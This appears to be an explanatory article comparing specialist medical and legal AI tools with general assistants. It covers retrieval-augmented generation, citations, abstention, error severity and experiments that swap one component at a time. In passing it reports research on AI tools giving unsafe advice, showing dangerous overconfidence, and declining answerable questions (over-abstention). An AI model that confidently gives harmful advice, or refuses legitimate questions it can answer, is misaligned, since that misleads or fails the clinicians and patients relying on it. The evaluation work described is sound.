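# Specialist AI tools and general assistants for high-stakes questions: which is safer, and when

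## What a specialist assistant is and what “safer” means

A specialist AI assistant is a program that answers questions in a single field, usually by connecting a language model to a chosen set of sources. OpenEvidence uses medical journals and guidelines to answer doctors' questions. CoCounsel, which lawyers use with the Westlaw legal database, draws on legal material. A general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, takes questions on any subject. People now bring serious questions to both kinds of assistant, such as whether a drug is safe in pregnancy or whether the deadline for an appeal has passed.

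Companies that sell specialist tools say these are safer for high-stakes questions because experts have vetted the material and readers can see where an answer comes from. General assistants run on some of the most capable models available and have adopted many of the same features. Which is safer depends on what a given tool contains and on what "safer" means.

### One question, two tools

When a clot blocks an artery in the brain, doctors can give a drug that dissolves it. Two such drugs are alteplase, which takes an hour to infuse, and tenecteplase, which is given as a single injection. In *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI*, Lee, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked two AI tools whether tenecteplase is safe and effective compared with alteplase in adults who qualify for this treatment. A committee of the American College of Emergency Physicians had recently answered the same question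 by systematic review. The tools were ChatGPT 4.0, which is now an old version, and Elicit, which searches and summarises research papers.

ChatGPT replied in under ten seconds. It restated the question under the headings doctors use for such questions (patients, treatment, comparison, outcomes), described three trials and two sets of guidelines "as of 2024", and concluded that tenecteplase appears to be a safe and effective alternative. Elicit took about ten minutes. It finds relevant articles and combines their data before writing a summary. Its summary reported similar results for the two drugs in most trials and increased risks in one. The committee advised using either drug and gave that recommendation the middle of its three grades of strength, while ChatGPT didn't grade its conclusion.

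The answers broadly agreed, though a single question could not have shown much about accuracy anyway. The tools differed in what they did between receiving the question and answering it, and a current ChatGPT may do some of the same work. For each prompt, it either searches the web or relies on what the model absorbed in training, according to Popular Science's *How ChatGPT search works*. If it searches, it typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, as OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains. If the rewriting leaves out a detail, such as the patient's age, the search won't include it.

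UpToDate Expert AI, a chatbot that the publisher Wolters Kluwer has added to its long-established medical reference work, handles missing details differently, by listing the assumptions behind its answers. In an example from *Bringing AI to UpToDate* (Southwick, 2025), the answer makes clear that a recommendation applies to an adult and not to a child, who would probably need a smaller dose. The tool also prompts the doctor for missing context, such as other illnesses or whether the patient is in intensive care, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers*.

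### The parts of a specialist tool

Nearly every such product is built on a base model, a language model that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The base model can understand a question and write a readable reply. Everything else that makes the product a specialist tool is added to this model, and few products have all the additions.

The most visible one is the corpus, the fixed collection of documents the tool may use for its answers. UpToDate Expert AI uses only UpToDate's own articles, the work of about 7,600 clinical experts. OpenEvidence started with freely available US government material and then bought licences. In a review titled *OpenEvidence*, the Toronto librarians Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) list agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, Wiley and Cochrane. A corpus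 also has its own slant. When the librarians asked for guidelines on cervical screening, 12 of OpenEvidence's 13 references were American, compared with 50 of 74 in the matching UpToDate article. Canadian doctors have to tell OpenEvidence that they are not in the United States if they want answers that fit their own system.

Something has to find the right page in all this. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first searches for relevant passages and then has the model write an answer from them. In a common design, the company cuts every document into short passages, and a small model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too. The software then scores each passage *d* against the question *q*, often by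 the cosine of the angle between them:

(q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The score is near 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Many systems add a keyword search, because drug names and case numbers need exact matches. The system puts the best-scoring passages into the language model's input with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages, and the model writes its reply.

The aim is grounding, which means tying each statement in the answer to a source that supports it. RAG makes grounding possible but does not guarantee it, because the model can still misread a passage or add a sentence from its training. Vendors do not always make this distinction. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* reports the company's claim that closing UpToDate Expert AI off from the wider web eliminates the chance of hallucination, meaning false or misleading output. In the same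 article, the company's chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, says that hallucinations persist even in systems built on medical content. Bonis's statement fits how RAG works better than the company's claim does.

Fine-tuning is another way of getting a field's knowledge into a tool. The company trains an existing model further on medical or legal text, which changes the model itself, whereas retrieval changes only the text the model is given when it writes. A RAG system can use a new guideline the day someone adds it to the corpus, but a fine-tuned model needs another round of training. Fine-tuning alone also doesn't enable a tool to point to the page behind a claim. A company can do both. OpenEvidence's chief executive has confirmed that its model was trained on the full text of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as Martyniuk and McNeil note, and the tool also searches the literature and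 links to it.

A specialist tool can also be limited in scope. A company can place standing instructions ahead of whatever the user types, or run a separate filter, so that the tool declines questions outside its field. Abstention means declining a question because the sources or the scope do not cover it. When Martyniuk and McNeil asked OpenEvidence for a poem about medicine, they got a notice that the question was out of scope. A medical question that the corpus does not cover is much harder to recognise than a request like this, and far more dangerous to answer anyway.

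The last two parts concern checking. Most specialist tools display citations, either as a linked list of references under the answer (OpenEvidence) or as links attached to particular statements (UpToDate Expert AI), which make a doubtful sentence quicker to trace. Some tools could also add an automatic citation check, in which a program, often another language model, compares each sentence with the passage it cites and flags or removes the ones that fail. This check is easy to confuse with grading the source, but an excellent trial can receive a high grade and still not support the sentence that cites it. Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* that OpenEvidence launched a feature in July 2026 that rates medical literature with GRADE, a standard framework for judging how much confidence a body of evidence deserves.

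### A difference of degree

The base model, the most expensive part, is often much the same in specialist and general assistants. Doximity, which makes a competing tool for doctors called DoxGPT, had physicians compare its answers with those of OpenEvidence, UpToDate and ChatGPT, and most of the time they saw little clinical difference. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) attributes this to the tools' “reliance on comparable foundational language models”. Doximity is describing its rivals as well as itself, but a maker of specialist tools has little to gain from saying this. OpenEvidence is a partial exception. Bruce's *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company unveiled three new production models and a model named Darwin, which scored 100% on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions.

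Meanwhile, general assistants have become more specialized. ChatGPT for Clinicians, which OpenAI launched in 2026 and offers free to verified US clinicians, combines OpenAI's frontier models (frontier models are among the most capable general models of their time) with a search of peer-reviewed literature. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the product takes its healthcare citations only from medical sources and has purpose-built citation tools, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. Hospitals can buy a related product that, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, also gives clinical answers with citations, drawn from studies and guidelines. By the list of parts above, both products are specialist tools, although they carry a general assistant's name.

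“ChatGPT” in a study's title therefore does not identify which system the researchers tested. The model alone, the model with web search and the version for clinicians are three different systems, and the first may share a base model with the specialist tool it is compared with. This may partly explain why results conflict. In one 2026 study, which Spichak (2026) describes in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, frontier models did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, while the physicians in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) preferred OpenEvidence to three general models.

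### Who uses which

The best count of American doctors' use of specialist assistants comes from OpenEvidence's own records. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, three of them from the company, published an analysis of these records in *JAMA* in October 2026. According to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, and monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. The company also claims that more than half of US physicians use it regularly, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Currier's *Have a Thorny Medical Question?* (2026). The same article cites a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a career information service for doctors, in which 45% used OpenEvidence, nearly triple the share who used ChatGPT.

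In a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, including the US, the order was reversed and ChatGPT led at 83%, according to eMarketer's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*. Geography probably explains some of the difference, since OpenEvidence gives free full access to verified professionals in the United States and Canada, and the survey also covered China and four European countries.

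A more familiar claim, that over 80% of American physicians use AI, comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), in which 81% reported “any awareness or use”. Among respondents, 72% had at least one application in their practice, and 9% were unsure what their practice offered. Only 39% used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, the use closest to asking it a clinical question. The other uses listed were largely paperwork and translation.

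Lawyers lean towards general assistants, at least in small practices. In the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), 62% of attorneys reported using AI. Of those users, 63% used ChatGPT (about 39% of all attorneys surveyed) and 30% used Westlaw or CoCounsel, the most popular legal product (about 19%). In autumn 2025, the legal software company 8am surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals and found that 69% used general tools and 42% used legal ones, according to LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026). More than four in five of those respondents worked alone or in firms of two to five lawyers. Among firms with at least 500 attorneys, all 40 that gave details to Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) used legal-specific AI in 2025.

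Many professionals use both kinds of tool for different tasks. *AI and the redesign of legal work* reports a January 2026 survey of 848 UK legal professionals by LexisNexis, which sells legal AI. Respondents preferred specialist platforms for legal research and formal drafting, and turned to general ones for lower-risk internal tasks. The physician Adam Rodman, by contrast, gives the general model the harder problems. He told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for a simple lookup, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

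Patients have less to choose from. OpenEvidence's chief executive says the product is for physicians only, and people without a verified account get a limited version with a weekly cap on questions.

### What “safer” means

The simplest measure of safety is how often a tool is wrong. OpenAI reports that physicians tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations before its launch and rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate. OpenEvidence reported 30 million questions and consultations for May 2026. At that volume, even a 0.4% error rate would mean about 120,000 faulty answers a month.

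Whether those 120,000 matter depends on how serious they are. A simple tally counts a wrong publication date and a wrong dose as one error each. Wolters Kluwer tested competing medical tools internally and told Fierce Healthcare about several serious failures, though it is an interested party and the article doesn't give a failure rate. One tool recommended carotid artery surgery for a patient who did not need it. Another suggested that a patient could abruptly stop an antidepressant known to cause withdrawal reactions. Both are errors of commission, which means recommending something that should not be done.

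An error of omission leaves out something that should be recommended, and it is harder to see because every sentence in the answer may be true. Researchers have begun to score these omissions. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), a language model checks each answer for missing information that the medical literature would recommend including and whose absence may harm the patient, then grades the harm from "none" to "high". *IatroBench* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4. In one harm-reduction scenario, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five runs and Claude Opus averaged 0, so the size of the omission can depend heavily on the model. A tool that declines every difficult question will commit few errors of commission, but its abstention may harm a patient who has nobody else to ask.

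The direction of a tool's errors also matters. In triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care, sending a healthy person to hospital wastes time and money, but telling someone with an emergency to wait can kill them. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer product, rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. Two tools with the same overall accuracy could differ widely in how often they make this error.

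What happens next depends on whether the user notices. One rough way to combine these considerations is to write the expected harm from a tool as a sum over the kinds of error it makes:

H = Σ pᵢ · sᵢ · (1 − cᵢ)

Here *p* is how often an error of that kind occurs, *s* is how severe the harm would be, and *c* is the chance that the user catches it before acting. Suppose one tool makes errors in 4 answers out of 100 and its users catch three quarters of them, while another makes errors in only 2 but its users catch one quarter. Users then miss 1 error per 100 answers with the first tool and 1.5 with the second, so if the errors are equally severe, the second tool does more harm even though it is more accurate.

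Those figures are invented, but the worry behind them is real. Bonis's main concern about hallucinations was that clinicians do not always recognise them. In the *JAMA* data, between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field, where mistakes are hardest to spot. Citations should help if people open them. However, Iamedicale's *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on a French-language site about medical AI, reports that the editorial accompanying the study warned that a reference does not guarantee that the source was read correctly or is relevant to the patient. Checking is also harder when the answer changes. Martyniuk and McNeil ran their screening question through OpenEvidence's in-depth report feature twice, a month apart, and received 13 references, then 23, so a colleague who repeats a search may be looking at different evidence.

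Finally, someone has to be responsible for the result, and at present that is mostly the professional. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* states that clinicians remain responsible for all care decisions and should verify information independently. Wolters Kluwer describes UpToDate Expert AI as a clinical decision support tool in the United States and some other jurisdictions, and as “reference-only” in the rest. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory measures that might increase their trust in AI, clear rules on liability came first. Law firms also appear to choose software partly for reassurance. Among firms in the 8am survey that had adopted legal-specific tools, 46% gave as a reason their confidence that the provider understood their ethical obligations, slightly more than the 43% who cited greater trust in the output. A patient who asks a chatbot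 about a symptom at home has no professional to check the answer or take responsibility for it.

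## What narrowing a tool can and cannot fix

Professionals carry most of the responsibility for what they do with an AI tool's answer, so companies sell specialist tools as something a professional can defend. Thomson Reuters (2026), which owns Westlaw and CoCounsel, makes the fullest version of this pitch in its standard for what it calls "Fiduciary-Grade AI". The standard calls for vetted sources, answers that a reader can trace, a system that recognises its limits, and testing by experts in the field. Makers of medical tools make a similar argument.

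### The makers' case

A tool that searches only vetted sources won't retrieve a bad web page, but this protection is partial because the base model has usually learned from many bad web pages in training. In law, vetting also means tracking whether a source is still valid, since a judgment can stay online for decades after a higher court has overruled it. Westlaw's KeyCite service puts a red flag on a case when at least one of its points is no longer good law, according to Ju's *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*, a Thomson Reuters guide for buyers. An ordinary web search may return the same case without a warning.

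The argument about tracing answers is strongest in law, where courts punish lawyers for citing cases that do not exist. Smyth (2026), in *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?*, writes that a general model cannot verify that a case exists or that a lawyer's brief describes it accurately. Smyth, who is general counsel of LexisNexis's legal business, calls the gap "architectural", meaning that the next round of training will not close it. This is a fair description of a model working from memory, but much less fair to a general assistant that can search for the judgment, open it and read it. Ju acknowledges that CoCounsel uses frontier models such as Claude, and that Claude users can connect it to Westlaw's research tool. So the architecture that matters is the search and the database around the model, which a general assistant can also have.

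Making a tool's limits known is harder. Thomson Reuters wants a system to bring the professional back in when it reaches the limit of what it can support, but the system first has to detect that it has reached that limit.

Finally, a narrow tool is easier to test, because testers know roughly what users will ask. If a tool answers 300 representative questions without a serious error, we can be 95% confident that its rate of serious errors is below about 1%. The hard part is making the questions representative. Lawyers wrote hundreds of tasks for CoCoBench, a Thomson Reuters benchmark (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The company also chose a well-bounded first job for Thomson, its own legal model. According to *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026), the model would start with structured document review, where there is a clear standard of accuracy. OpenEvidence is limited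 to medicine, but it takes questions from the whole field, so a few hundred test questions cover very little of what doctors ask it.

### The case for general models

Answering a hard question takes more than finding a source. The system also needs a capable model to work out which facts about the patient matter, or what to do when two guidelines conflict. MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that general models often outperform smaller bespoke ones once they are large and complex enough to take in material from specialist fields.

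In 2024 Harvey, which builds AI for law firms, published BigLaw Bench, a set of legal tasks for testing models. Less than a year later, Harvey (2025) reported that seven models, once fitted into its platform, outperformed the system it had originally tested. Base models' scores on the benchmark rose from 60% to 90%, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026). Harvey has continued to specialise, and has since introduced Tenet, a legal model made by training Kimi K3 further. Kimi K3 is a general model, and Thomson Reuters also started from an open-source general model, so both companies are building on general progress as much as competing with it.

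Another argument for general assistants is that their users can get a new model as soon as its maker releases it, whereas a careful specialist company will repeat its tests before switching. Even a new model may not know about recent events, however. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation in which language models struggled with questions about newly approved drugs. Retrieval from a specialist corpus can fill such gaps, but so can web search, which may reach a new guideline before an editor has added it to a curated article.

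Some questions also cross fields. A lorry driver with diabetes who is about to start insulin needs to know how to avoid low blood sugar at the wheel and whether the change affects their licence. A medical corpus probably covers blood sugar but may have nothing on licensing. If the tool answers only the medical half, it has made an error of omission, and the driver may not realise the answer is incomplete. A general assistant can at least attempt both halves. With narrow tools, the user has to know in advance which fields a question belongs to.

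### Following one question through a RAG system

Suppose a 66-year-old man who has never had heart disease asks whether he should start taking low-dose aspirin every day to prevent a heart attack. *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022), from the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel, recommends against starting aspirin for this purpose in people 60 or older without known cardiovascular disease. A RAG system with this document in its corpus should answer correctly, but it has to complete several steps first, and losses at each step compound. Harvey gives the example of a three-step job in which a system completes 80% of the work at each step and so finishes only about half of it.

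The trouble can begin when the system rewrites the question as a search query. "Aspirin heart attack prevention" would lose the man's age and medical history, and the answer depends on both. Rewriting can also build a wrong guess into the query. Kim and colleagues tried a method in which a model reasons about the case and then searches based on that reasoning. In one case involving a child, the model initially favoured parvovirus B19 infection, so it searched for that and never retrieved the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

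Even a good query fails if nobody put the document in the corpus. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024), an early list of what goes wrong in RAG, puts this case first. It notes that the system should reply that it doesn't know, but that a question close to the corpus's subject can lead it to answer anyway. In other cases the document is there but the search misses it, sometimes because of how the software cut it into passages. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. It missed the passage with the answer, which called the Philippines only "the country". A search could miss a passage of aspirin advice in the same way if the passage had lost its heading.

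Misses like these can be common. Kim and colleagues built a conventional RAG system and had medical experts check the 16 top-ranked passages for each of 200 medical questions. For 31% of the questions, none of the passages contained any fact needed for an adequate answer.

The system might instead find an outdated document. In 2016 the Task Force advised people aged 60 to 69 with a raised cardiovascular risk to decide individually whether to take aspirin, and it recommended the drug to many people in their fifties. The 2016 and 2022 versions share most of their vocabulary, so a search that scores passages by similarity of meaning will give them nearly the same score. A filter that removes superseded advice solves the problem if somebody keeps it current. Such a filter is probably the clearest advantage of a well-run corpus over the open web, where old advice can stay up for years.

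An irrelevant passage can do similar damage. Doctors widely use aspirin to prevent a second heart attack, and a passage about that use contains all the right words but concerns a different kind of patient. In Kim and colleagues' test, only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant. The language model then has to pick the good ones, and 41.3% of the retrieved passages cited by GPT-4o, now an old model, were relevant. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer.

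Retrieving more passages does not always improve answers. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found in its tests that larger retrievals included the right passage more often, but answers were best with a moderate number of passages and got worse with more.

A model can also receive the right passage and misread it. The Task Force advises against *starting* aspirin at 60 or older. For people who already take it, the Task Force suggests it may be reasonable to consider stopping around 75. A model that confuses starting with continuing would give this man the right answer but mislead his 68-year-old neighbour, who has taken aspirin for ten years. A quick look at the citation would not expose the error, because the link leads to the correct page. Kim and colleagues found a similar mistake about ibuprofen. GPT-4o gave 400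 mg as the safest single dose and cited a study that used that dose but did not address which dose was safe.

The last step is synthesis, where the model combines several passages into advice. In 2016 the Task Force counted protection against bowel cancer among aspirin's benefits, but by 2022 it judged the evidence for this inadequate. A model that received both documents could combine the newer heart figures with the older bowel cancer benefit and conclude that aspirin is worthwhile, with a genuine source for every sentence. Even the 2022 figures alone are easy to combine badly. In the trials, low-dose aspirin reduced the odds of a nonfatal heart attack by 12% and raised the odds of major gastrointestinal bleeding by 58%. Weighing these percentages against each other requires knowing how common each event is at a given age, so the Task Force commissioned a simulation to do it.

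How often each error occurs depends on the system. Leung and colleagues ran a RAG system modelled on those in industry on 3,108 questions from fields including law, medicine and finance, then used a language model to sort the 832 wrong answers by main cause. Missed retrieval accounted for 229 of them, passages cut off from their context for 207, and misinterpretation for 178. Fabrication, which is what many people mean by hallucination, accounted for only 34. The sorting was rough, since the model's labels matched those of human annotators on the responsible stage only 57.8% of the time. The categories also excluded faults in the corpus, such as outdated documents.

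Cutting the documents at sentence boundaries and passing more passages to the model reduced wrong answers from 832 to 534, but misinterpretations only fell from 178 to 164. A good corpus and good search can fix many of the problems that arise before the model starts writing. A better base model is likely to help more with misreading and poor synthesis.

### How good the search has to be

A rough calculation shows how much rests on retrieval. All the numbers in it are invented. Let *r* be the probability that a specialist tool finds the right source. When it does, 4% of its answers are wrong. When it doesn't, it abstains half the time, and 40% of the answers it gives the rest of the time are wrong. Its overall share of wrong answers is then

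W = 0.04r + 0.5 × 0.40 × (1 − r) = 0.04r + 0.20(1 − r)

Suppose a general model answers every question and gets 8% of them wrong. The specialist tool gives fewer wrong answers only if W is below 0.08, which requires *r* to exceed 0.75.

At *r* = 0.85, the specialist tool errs 6.4% of the time and leaves 7.5% of questions unanswered. If an unanswered question does a quarter as much harm as an error, the total harm is equivalent to an error rate of 0.064 + 0.25 × 0.075, or about 8.3%, slightly more than the general model's 8%.

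| Invented example | Wrong answers | Unanswered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, r = 0.65 | 9.6% | 17.5% | 14.0% |
| Specialist, r = 0.75 | 8.0% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Specialist, r = 0.85 | 6.4% | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| Specialist, r = 0.95 | 4.8% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| General model | 8.0% | 0% | 8.0% |

With this penalty for declining to answer, the specialist tool needs an *r* of about 0.86 to do better than the general assistant. At *r* = 0.85, it declines 7.5 of every 100 questions, and it would have answered more of these correctly (4.5) than incorrectly (3).

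Counting an unanswered question as a quarter of a wrong answer is only a guess. A quarter is probably too high for a hospital doctor who can ask a colleague and too low for a patient who can't. Many tests implicitly count the two as equally bad. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual ways of training and grading models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test counts only correct answers, the specialist tool at *r* = 0.85 scores 86.1% and the general model 92%, even though the specialist tool makes fewer errors.

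In Kim and colleagues' test, the search returned nothing useful for 31% of questions. At that rate, *r* can be 0.69 at most, which is too low for the specialist tool to win, though a commercial product may well search better. The assumption that a tool can miss the source and still answer correctly looks sound. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that leading models of the time answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the retrieved text was insufficient, often because they had learned the answer in training.

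The assumption that the tool abstains on half of its misses may be too generous, because retrieved text can make a model less willing to abstain. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no retrieved text but only 18.6% when it had some. Small models also abstain less when a page nearly answers the question than when it is silent on it. In *CLADE* (2026), silent pages raised their abstention by 28.5 percentage points over having no page. Pages that gave only the broad family of the answer, such as a type of pneumonia but not the specific one, raised it by 14.7 points, and the models guessed more instead. Instructing a model to abstain is not a dependable fix either, according to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), which tested small models on passages with a plausible but false answer planted in them. In the invented example,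 a tool that abstained on only a fifth of its misses would err 8.2% of the time at *r* = 0.85 and lose its advantage.

Models can also decline to answer when they have enough information. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports a 12% rate of this over-abstention for a large version of the open-weight model Qwen3. At that rate, the tool in the example would leave almost 18% of questions unanswered at *r* = 0.85.

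The general model's rate will not stay at 8%. If it fell to 4%, the specialist tool would only match it even with perfect retrieval, unless the specialist tool also adopted a better model.

### What each side predicts

If Smyth is right that the gap is architectural, specialist tools should keep their lead as general models improve. If the gap is mostly one of capability, both the lead and the benefit of adding retrieval should shrink with each release. Kim and colleagues did find that retrieval helped less among the strongest models they tested. But they used benchmarks and published cases, much of which a strong model may already have learned, so their result does not rule out the makers' case. The makers' tools should do best on material no model could have learned in training, such as last month's guideline or a hospital's own protocols. Web search can find the guideline if it is public,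 but not the private protocols.

The two sides also disagree about what would happen if a general model had the specialist's sources. Thomson Reuters has run something close to this test. It first gave its own model access to Westlaw and another of its legal databases, gave rival frontier models a web search engine, and tested them all on the same 53 legal research questions. Its own model did best on completeness and on whether the cited sources supported its claims. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) points out that this tested the material the models could search more than the models themselves. When LawNext asked how the rivals did with the same material, Hron replied that the company had tested that too, with a simpler set-up than CoCounsel's. The four models scored between 0.81 and 0.91, and Thomson Reuters's model scored 0.89,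 so at least one general model beat it. Together, the two tests support using a curated corpus but give little support for using a narrow model.

Comparing two finished products cannot separate those effects. Kim and colleagues recommend testing the same model with and without retrieval, under matched settings and on the kinds of questions users will ask. They also recommend repeating the test whenever the model, the search or the corpus changes.

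To test the claim that a specialist tool's limits are known, testers need questions that its corpus cannot answer, including near misses like those in *CLADE*. If the makers are right, their tools will decline these questions and still answer the ones they can support. Testers would have to report wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a single accuracy score hides the trade-off between them. If the case for general models is right, specialist tools will answer questions like the lorry driver's but leave out the part that lies outside their field. Testers cannot detect this omission if they draw all their questions from one field.

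## Experiments that change one component at a time

Several research groups have now run the kind of experiment that Kim and colleagues recommend. Each group keeps its questions fixed, changes one part of the system, such as the retrieved text or the model's training, and compares the answers. Nearly all of this work is medical, and most of it uses open models, which researchers can download and alter.

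### Changing only the evidence

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports SaFE-Scale, an experiment in which 34 models answered the same 200 text-only multiple-choice questions about radiology. A radiologist had labelled every answer option in advance, marking it "high-risk" if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. This let the team count dangerous mistakes separately from other ones. They also counted "dangerous overconfidence", in which a model chose a risky wrong answer and mostly stuck to it when asked again.

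Each model answered the questions under six conditions. In the first, it received only the question and the options. The second added "clean evidence", an explanation by the radiologist, typically about 32 words long. The third added one distracting sentence to that explanation. The other three used retrieved text. Standard RAG used a single search of Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. Agentic RAG searched the same site and reasoned in several steps, then gave the model a structured report. The last condition filled the model's input with as many retrieved passages as would fit.

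| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | High-risk share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
| Clean evidence plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |
| Standard RAG | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| Agentic RAG | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |
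| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 41% |

The first three columns of figures are averages over the 34 models, and the last follows from the first two.

Clean evidence made all 34 models more accurate and less prone to high-risk errors. However, the radiologist who wrote it knew the correct answer and explained why it was correct. A real search can't be relied on to find such a passage, so the paper treats this condition as an upper limit. Even then, the models got 5.9% of questions wrong, somewhat more than the 4% assumed in the previous section's invented calculation for a tool that had found the right source.

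Retrieval fell far short of that limit. Agentic RAG delivered about a fifth of the gain in accuracy (4.6 of 20.6 points) and slightly less of the fall in high-risk errors (1.7 of 9.4 points). Average dangerous overconfidence did not fall, and it rose in 18 of the 34 models. Standard RAG gave fewer correct answers than agentic RAG but also fewer high-risk errors. The difference in high-risk errors is only one or two questions in 200 for each model, which is too small to read much into. The difference in dangerous overconfidence is larger, at nearly five questions.

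The divergence is smaller than the paper's title suggests. About 45% of wrong answers were high-risk when the models had only the question, compared with about 44% when they also had clean evidence. Clean evidence made dangerous errors rarer by making all errors rarer. On a 100-point measure of confidence, based on how consistently a model repeats its answer, high-risk errors under clean evidence still averaged 85.4, compared with 98.5 for correct answers. A user who checked a dangerous answer by asking again would often get the same one.

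The authors also calculate that the condition explains 43% of the variation in accuracy across the experiment, while the model's family (Llama, Gemma and so on) explains 9%. Two of the six conditions came close to giving the answer away and probably account for much of the 43%, so the result is weaker support than it seems for the specialist-tool makers' argument that the sources matter more than the model. The absolute error rates are also uncertain, because a second radiologist who labelled all the options independently agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, since the same labels apply to all six.

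The distracting sentence was mild by design, since the radiologist could not add anything that made the question ambiguous or the correct answer wrong. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, but high-risk errors rose by about a third, from 2.6% to 3.5%, and dangerous overconfidence rose by nearly half. Real sources can conflict more sharply. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) took questions from Australian consumer medicine leaflets and retrieved research abstracts from different years to answer them. Contradictions between very similar abstracts made the models' answers less accurate and less consistent. Ranking passages by similarity does not prevent this, just as it could not separate the old aspirin advice from the new.

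### Why ordinary retrieval adds so little

Kim and colleagues had experts read free-text answers from the same models with and without retrieval. With a conventional RAG system, the share of GPT-4o's responses that the experts rated factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0%. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval mainly made the answers less complete. When the search failed to find support for an essential fact, the model included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% without retrieval.

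The team then improved the search by rewriting queries and filtering out irrelevant passages. On published clinical cases from *JAMA*, Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.0 points higher with the improved search than with no retrieval. GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, scored 5.0 points lower with conventional retrieval than with none, and the improved search only brought it back to about its original score. One likely reason is that irrelevant passages can mislead even a model that already knows the material.

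In a blinded review of 40 dermatology cases, the improved search gave better answers on average but did not reduce the worst mistakes. It raised the share of clinically appropriate diagnoses among the top three suggestions from 36.7% without retrieval to 46.7%, but the system missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases both with and without retrieval. Forty cases are too few to rule out a modest reduction in these misses, but accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

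### Training the model on medicine

By 2024, developers were routinely fine-tuning new open general models on medical text, and they usually reported that the medical version did better. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared ten medical language models with the exact models they came from. They chose the best prompt for each model, because a prompt that suits one can lower the other's score, and counted a win only if the difference was statistically significant. On questions about clinical notes, the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. One possible reason is that the general models had already learned from much of the same medical text.

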